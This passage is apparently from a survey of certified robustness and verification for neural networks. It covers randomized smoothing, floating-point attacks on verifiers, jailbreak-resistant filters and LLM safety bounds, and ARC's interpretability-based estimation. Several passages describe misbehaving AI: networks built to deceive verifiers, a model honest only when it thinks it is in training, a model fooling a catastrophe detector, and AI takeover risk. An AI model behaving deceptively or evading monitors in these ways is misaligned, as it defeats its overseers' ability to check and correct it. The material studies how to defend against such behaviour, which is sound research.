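The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the photograph. Altering the photograph moves the whole cloud. The network calls 90% of the original cloud "cat". In the worst case, where the move loses "cat" votes fastest, the other 10% all lies beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. After a move of 0.5, about 61% of the cloud is still on the "cat" side. After a move of 0.64, the centre sits on the boundary and the vote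 is tied. A network with exactly this boundary could exist, so nobody can certify a larger distance from the vote shares alone.

### A guarantee about the vote, with a chance of error

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which consists of the network, the noise and the vote. The original network may still change its answer after a tiny alteration, so a company that wants the guarantee has to deploy the noise and the vote too. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues could classify a photograph in 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the system abstain by finding an alteration within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

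Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of a large network, so Cohen's team estimated them. They used 100 copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share that holds with 99.9% confidence. About 90,300 "cat" votes would be enough for a limit of 0.9. The theorem is proved mathematically, but its premise, that p_A is at least 0.9, rests on sampling, so each reported radius has up to a one in a thousand chance of being too large. Someone who certified 50,000 photographs this way should allow for about 50 such errors.

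In return, the theorem assumes nothing about how the network works. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the certificate depends only on the class probabilities, so the method works for any classifier that someone can run. The trusted base includes the sampling program, its source of random numbers and the machine that runs the network, but no longer a complicated verifier. Anyone with the network can check the result by repeating the sampling.

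The repeated runs are slow. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify a standard set of 50,000 at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The choice of σ is also a compromise. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so large radii need heavy noise, which hides the detail the network needs. Sun, Mao and Vechev note in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that no single noise level works well for both small and large radii. They use another smoothed network to choose the level for each photograph.

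### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and his co-authors trained their network on noisy pictures because ordinary classifiers do badly on them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues removed the noise instead. They placed a diffusion model, a network that generates images by turning noise into pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. Together, the two networks had 857 million parameters, about six times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition.

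In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues later trained the classifier on the diffusion model's worst mistakes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes a single network that handles the noise itself, which cuts the time per photograph. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

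| Method | Photographs tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model*, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The 74% in the last row isn't clearly better than Carlini's 71.1%, because a test on 100 photographs has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The classifiers also differ in size. The consistency model paper reports a rerun of Carlini's method with a smaller classifier, which certified 61.0% at a radius of 0.5.

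DensePure, a method from 2022, still has some of the highest published figures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 67.0% for a radius of 1.0 and 42.2% for a radius of 2.0. According to *DensePure* (2022), the method cleans each noisy copy 40 times and takes a vote among the results. In the consistency-model tests, a version with 5 such votes and a smaller classifier took 52 minutes per photograph and certified 38.4% at a radius of 1.0.

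Smoothing is no longer the only method that works at this scale. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with one to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Suppose such a network answers "cat" when its score is positive, and the score for a photograph is 0.6. The score can't change by more than the photograph does, so no alteration smaller than 0.6 can bring it to zero. This guarantee needs no noise or vote and has no chance of sampling error, but it applies only to networks built from such layers.

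### Stable answers that are wrong

Cohen's theorem guarantees that small enough changes to an input won't change the smoothed classifier's answer, but not that the answer is right. At the lowest noise level tested on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right about 67% of the time. Many of the photographs it got wrong could still receive a certificate for the wrong class. Researchers exclude these when they calculate certified accuracy because they know the labels, but a user with a new photograph doesn't know its label and so can't tell whether the certified answer is right.

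A certificate also can't show whether someone has already tampered with the input. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a certified radius of 0.3, and an attacker alters it by 0.5. The altered photograph might get its own valid certificate for "dog", with a radius of 0.2, so someone who receives only that version would see the wrong label certified. The two certificates don't conflict, because no picture lies within both distances.

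Pixel distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Brightening every colour value in a photograph by 10 steps out of 255 leaves the subject clear, but it is a distance of about 15, far beyond any radius in the table. If the decimal point in "£1.00" covers three pixels in a greyscale scan of a cheque, erasing it changes the amount to £100 but is a distance of only about 1.7. If a network that reads cheques has a certified radius of 2 for this scan, it provably gives the same answer for both amounts, so it must be wrong about one of them.

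Certified accuracy is an average over the test photographs. A figure of 71% indicates how often the method will succeed on similar photographs, but each new photograph still needs its own vote and certificate. The average may not apply to photographs taken through a dirty lens. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, worry that the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more than these certificates provide, which could itself create a security risk. They also found that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing certification schemes.

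### When the chip rounds

The rounding errors that complicated the verification competition can also invalidate a proof that treats a network's sums as exact. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^17 + 1 rounds to 10^17, so (10^17 + 1) − 10^17 gives 0, while (10^17 − 10^17) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from the verifier and get a different result.

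Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find counterexamples to two verifiers' claims. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for the network's exact output, from practical soundness, where they hold for the number the deployed machine produces. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

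They designed those networks to deceive. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when two scores are almost equal. But a company can't assume this about a network from a supplier it doesn't trust, even if the network comes with a proof. Szász and his co-authors argue that practical soundness would take far more computation than today's tools use.

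Smoothing avoids part of the problem, because the votes come from the network as it runs, rounding included. That helps only if the machine serving users rounds the same way as the one that did the sampling. The theorem also assumes noise from a perfect bell curve, which a computer can only approximate.

### Certificates for language models

For text, researchers can measure the size of a change by counting edited words. One way to smooth a text classifier is to run it on many copies of the text, each with words deleted at random, and take the most common label.

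Suppose each word of an email has a 90% chance of deletion, and a spam filter labels at least 95% of the shortened copies as spam. A spammer then replaces r words. All r disappear from a copy with probability 0.9^r, which makes it identical to a copy of the original email. The share of copies labeled spam can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^r. Five replacements can lower the share by up to 41 percentage points, to 54%, so most copies are still labeled spam. Six can lower it by up to 47 points, to 48%, so a spam majority is no longer guaranteed.

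*AdaptDel* (2025) refines this idea by adapting the deletion rate to the input. It also covers inserted and removed words, whereas the earlier method RanMASK covers only replacements. AdaptDel's certificates allowed more edits than RanMASK's on average, especially for long texts, though its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower.

A filter can also resist added words. Attackers sometimes append strange text to a forbidden request to get a chatbot to comply. Engineers could have the filter check the prompt as received, then without its last word, then without its last two, and so on up to 20, and refuse the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, adding up to 20 words at the end can't get it through, because one of the versions checked is the original. But each prompt then needs 21 checks, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The guarantee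 also doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise even without added words.

Chatbots are harder to certify than filters because they usually choose each word partly at random, so one prompt can lead to an enormous number of answers. It is therefore natural to bound the probability of a harmful answer. If 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt are all harmless, the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.5%, with 99% confidence. The lower limit is still zero, so a million requests could produce thousands of harmful answers or none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to raise the lower limit by steering the model towards harmful answers while keeping the bound rigorous.

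*BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer meets a stated condition, rather than estimating it from samples. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a program can add up the probabilities of the answers it has examined. Suppose the examined answers that meet the condition have a total probability of 80%, and those that violate it have a total of 5%. The other 15% is unexamined, so the chance of meeting the condition is between 80% and 95%. If a company requires at least 90%, the program must examine more answers to determine whether the model meets that requirement. These bounds are certain, but they apply only to one model, one prompt and one condition that a program can test.

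*Lumos* (2025) gives figures for two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers combined each of ten prompts with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (texts meant to get round a model's safety training) and bounded the probability of a safe answer. For six of the prompts, Qwen's lower limit was between 0.75 and 0.80 and its upper limit was 1, so the model might always be safe on them or might fail one time in five. For three others the upper limit was 0.21, so the certificate established that Qwen's answers were unsafe at least 79% of the time. Llama's average limits were further apart, at 0.39 and 0.90, so its safety is even less certain.

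None of these results carries over to a new prompt. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) instead covers a distribution of prompts. It is about a judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answers are safe. Researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones on a sample of prompts and answers, then calculate an upper limit on its error rate. The limit holds, with a chosen confidence, for future prompts from the same distribution.

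That distribution can include known attacks, but the model that writes the answers, its standing instructions and the mix of prompts all have to stay the same. If a change at the company alters the distribution, somebody has to recalculate the limit. An attacker can also alter the distribution by repeatedly sending a prompt that the judge gets wrong.

### In defence of narrow certificates

For years, researchers proposed ways to protect networks from adversarial examples, and other researchers broke most of them with stronger attacks. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a way out of this "cat-and-mouse game". If a certificate is valid, no alteration within the radius can change the answer, even if it comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

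The same paper treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, which is a sensible way to read the figures. A network that an attacker can fool with an invisible alteration is a poor choice for a security camera, but passing the test isn't enough to make a network suitable.

Local robustness is more useful when a network's inputs are measurements. If a car's distance sensor is accurate to within half a metre, a proof that the network's braking command stays the same for every distance within half a metre of the reading rules out sensor error as a cause of a wrong command. The radius comes from the sensor's specifications, so nobody has to guess which changes a person would notice. Such controllers are often small enough to verify with exact tools, so engineers don't need a statistical certificate. They still have to show that the command is right, which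 requires a model of how the car moves.

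## Proofs built on an understanding of a network's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network reaches its answers, which range-tracking verifiers and votes among noisy copies do not do. They work backwards from the weights to the algorithm that training produced. Some hope to use such an explanation to prove facts about the network's behaviour on all its inputs, which is the closest anyone now comes to the original hope of proving something about the agent itself.

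### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers. They trained 151 of them, from different random starting weights, to name the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they answer correctly for 99.92% of lists.

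There are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. But each extra number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

The researchers found that all 151 networks use much the same method. An attention step gives each number in the list a weight, and the network copies the number with the most weight to its output. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the list 5, 60, 12, 58, the 60 gets about 12 times the weight of the 58. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in about 0.01% of lists.

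Each of their shorter proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem, proved in the ordinary way, that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never outputs a number higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on one network's weights, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy.

One such program checks only simplified lists, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. For [5, 60, 12, 58], these include [5, 60, 5, 58] and [12, 60, 12, 58]. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on every simplified list made from a list's numbers is also right on the original list. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful one is present.

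| What the proof uses | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it tries every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| The network's main parts and simplified lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| How attention depends on size, as well | 70.2% | 2 million |
| A simpler version of one minor part, as well | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error from simplifying | 0.0003% | 2 million |

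The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But proving 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, although it fails on only about 13,000. That would be a poor guarantee if a single wrong answer could cause a disaster.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on another 604 networks with different list lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits. Among proofs of the same length, limits tended to be tighter for networks that more closely fitted the simple account of attention. A proof can therefore also test an explanation, since a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak limit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method this way and cites two later papers on it, by Wu and colleagues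 (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

### Why small errors ruin the proof

No explanation of a trained network is exact. After the researchers had described the main pattern in the attention step, small irregularities remained in the weights. Removing some of them hardly changed the network's accuracy, but a proof must still allow for the most harmful way they could combine.

Suppose 10,000 such irregularities each change a score by 0.001, either up or down. If the directions are unrelated, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. If they all point the same way, the total is 10. A network whose right answer leads by 1 would be safe in the first case and wrong in the second, so the proof fails unless someone can show that the changes don't line up.

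Gross and colleagues met this problem when simplifying four tables of weights that the network multiplies together. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst-case limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting accuracy limit was useless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the full tables, but that made the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network don't build up. Their networks also lacked several standard components of language models, and in a deeper network errors can combine across more layers.

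The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the research, went further in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal because proof is "too strict". Mathematicians have the same trouble with the digits of π, which look random although nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time. ARC proposed assuming there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out.

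### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate this kind of reasoning with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A whole number near x has a chance of about 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about 1 in 14. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" have nothing to do with each other, then

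`chance that both are prime ≈ 1/ln x × 1/ln x`

Adding this up for every x to a million gives about 6,250 pairs, but the actual number is 8,169. Part of the difference arises because x + 2 is odd when x is a prime above 2, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Correcting for this and for similar effects of other small divisors raises the estimate to about 8,250.

The same reasoning predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The estimate is reasonable until someone notices this connection, which shows that it is badly wrong. A proof can't be overturned in this way, because it has already ruled out every connection that would make its conclusion false.

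Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker can't confirm anything until it receives a complete proof. They listed six properties a good estimator should have, such as keeping its estimates consistent with any proof it receives and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no estimator with all six. They also expected that a valid new argument would sometimes make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search for a formal definition.

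ARC judges an explanation by how much surprise it leaves, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of guessing a coin toss correctly. Its example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so in every case one of them is true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

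For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC replaced the worst-case limits on the errors with estimates of their likely size. This gave accuracy estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits were.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Suppose a model would do something catastrophic on one prompt in a billion. A company that tests ten million prompts has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then send the model a billion prompts a day, it will fail about once a day.

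An explanation of the model's internals might reveal a danger without any observed failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Measuring that directly would take around 10^18 test inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the chance of each condition separately.

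The estimate is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual prompt triggers all three, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that had learned to misbehave on a particular signal would have this kind of hidden connection between the conditions.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two kinds of method for making such estimates on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to possible outputs, then uses that distribution to estimate the chance of scores too extreme to appear in the sample. Both did better than random testing, but importance sampling,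 which relies less on the model's internal structure, did best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It explains how an independence assumption can bias one extrapolation method. The method splits the model's internal state on each input into two components and recombines components from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. It first transforms the data to remove correlations between the components, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, but recombining them would give the impossible pair u = 1, u² = 0 a probability of one in nine.

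### Competing with random testing

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, a "mechanistic" method given a suitable explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computing.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^100 possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that someone tries. Random testing suggests an average output of 1. If a mechanistic method starts from a default guess of 0 and has no explanation for the results, its estimate should be 100/2^100, which is almost 0. This makes sense if a network might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

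The Alignment Research Center's main success so far is with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer in turn, without ever running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, with about as much arithmetic as N random tests.

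These results are good, but they are for networks that do nothing useful. Training creates particular connections among many units that the method doesn't track. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper. It offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, and the contest's first phase had closed by 18 August 2026, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026).

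Progress on trained networks has been much slower. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully explained one with 10 weights and calculated from its structure that it fails on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand one with 32 weights. They failed to explain the next one they studied in depth, which has 432 weights. They identified what several of its 16 hidden units compute, but most of the others had too many connections to separate. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as random testing does.

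Gross and colleagues could prove a limit for networks with 8,300 weights because their task was easier to explain and a proof allows worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts. ARC's standard is higher because its explanation must account for the network's actual accuracy.

### What an estimate gives up

Accuracy can't fall below a proved lower bound of 95.3%, but an estimate of 95.3% can be too high or too low. Nobody can say by how much without knowing which connections the estimator missed. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the estimates robust, but no theorem shows when a search is thorough enough.

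The estimate also has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, because ARC doesn't require its estimator to verify the explanation it receives. Under ARC's plan, an algorithm would build the explanation by tracking the network during training, and the accuracy guarantee would hold on average over the randomness of training. People would have to trust that the algorithm had tracked the real training run and recorded the results.

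ARC wants to watch a network's structure form during training because studying the finished weights might not work. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless. Watching training might avoid the problem, but it wouldn't help a company that downloads a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

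### Turning a network into code

Another approach, on which Tegmark and Omohundro pinned their hopes, is to extract a readable program from the network and use that instead.

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues present MIPS, a system that automatically converts simple algorithms learned by a network into Python. They call this a modest first step. They used recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update a small internal memory.

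A network that adds two binary numbers column by column only needs to store whether to carry a 1. If its memory always settles near one of two points, a program can label those points 0 and 1, record what the network does for each of the eight combinations of two digits and a carry, and search for a short formula that fits. The result is the addition program from the section on AI-written software, and engineers can prove it correct with the same invariant.

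Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 simple tasks. It solved 32, while GPT-4, when asked to write programs for the tasks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 couldn't. Language models can now often write such programs and their proofs directly, which weakens the case for extracting code on tasks like these.

Extraction would matter more for abilities that nobody can program, such as recognising a face or judging whether an argument is sound. But it's unclear whether short programs for these abilities exist. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network may be as big as the network and just as hard for a person to read.

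A program that performs the same task as a network may also work differently from it. ARC's researchers built by hand a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 99% accuracy, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to it. A proof about the handmade network therefore doesn't apply to the trained one. To benefit from such a proof, a company would have to replace the trained network with the code and accept any loss of ability.

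### Can this reach the largest models?

The best argument for studying a network's internals is that the other methods don't address its motives. Gatekeepers and proof checkers don't show how a model will behave without them, but an explanation of why it behaves well might. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned in 2026 as its executive director, gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Tests during training would never reveal this, but an account of the mechanism could.

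The largest AI models have far more than a billion times as many weights as the largest trained network that ARC thinks it understands. ARC's answer is that computers will do the explaining, just as they do the training. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts about the obstacles to this. A defender quoted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* replies that similar doubts would once have applied to training. People could have asked how training would get a network with limited room to memorise separate facts about falling apples and pears in some cases and learn a general rule in others. Training turned out to manage this, but that doesn't show that explanation will succeed too, because a method that finds a behaviour may be unable to explain it.

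Even a complete explanation of a network wouldn't supply a specification. Gross and colleagues could state their property in one line, because everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest. Nobody has written a formula that takes a model and a conversation and determines whether the model is deceiving someone. Checking whether the model's answers are true wouldn't be enough, because that could count honest mistakes as deception and miss answers that are true but misleading.

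ARC's plan avoids this problem by using other AI models as a "catastrophe detector" that labels each output safe or catastrophic. The property can then be defined precisely as how often the detector raises an alarm. But *Competing with sampling* concedes that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. An accurate estimate that an alarm is very unlikely would then give no protection.

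ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, nobody has managed to turn this idea into a well-defined conjecture. The researcher thinks the most neglected part of the plan is the question of what to align a model to. Estimating a model's future behaviour would also require a mathematical description of its future inputs, and ARC has only begun to consider how to build one from real data.

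In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the project as two bets. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

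He defends the work as a backup, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He roughly estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. These figures are one person's judgement, but they are modest for someone recruiting staff. He also thinks that if the technical approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
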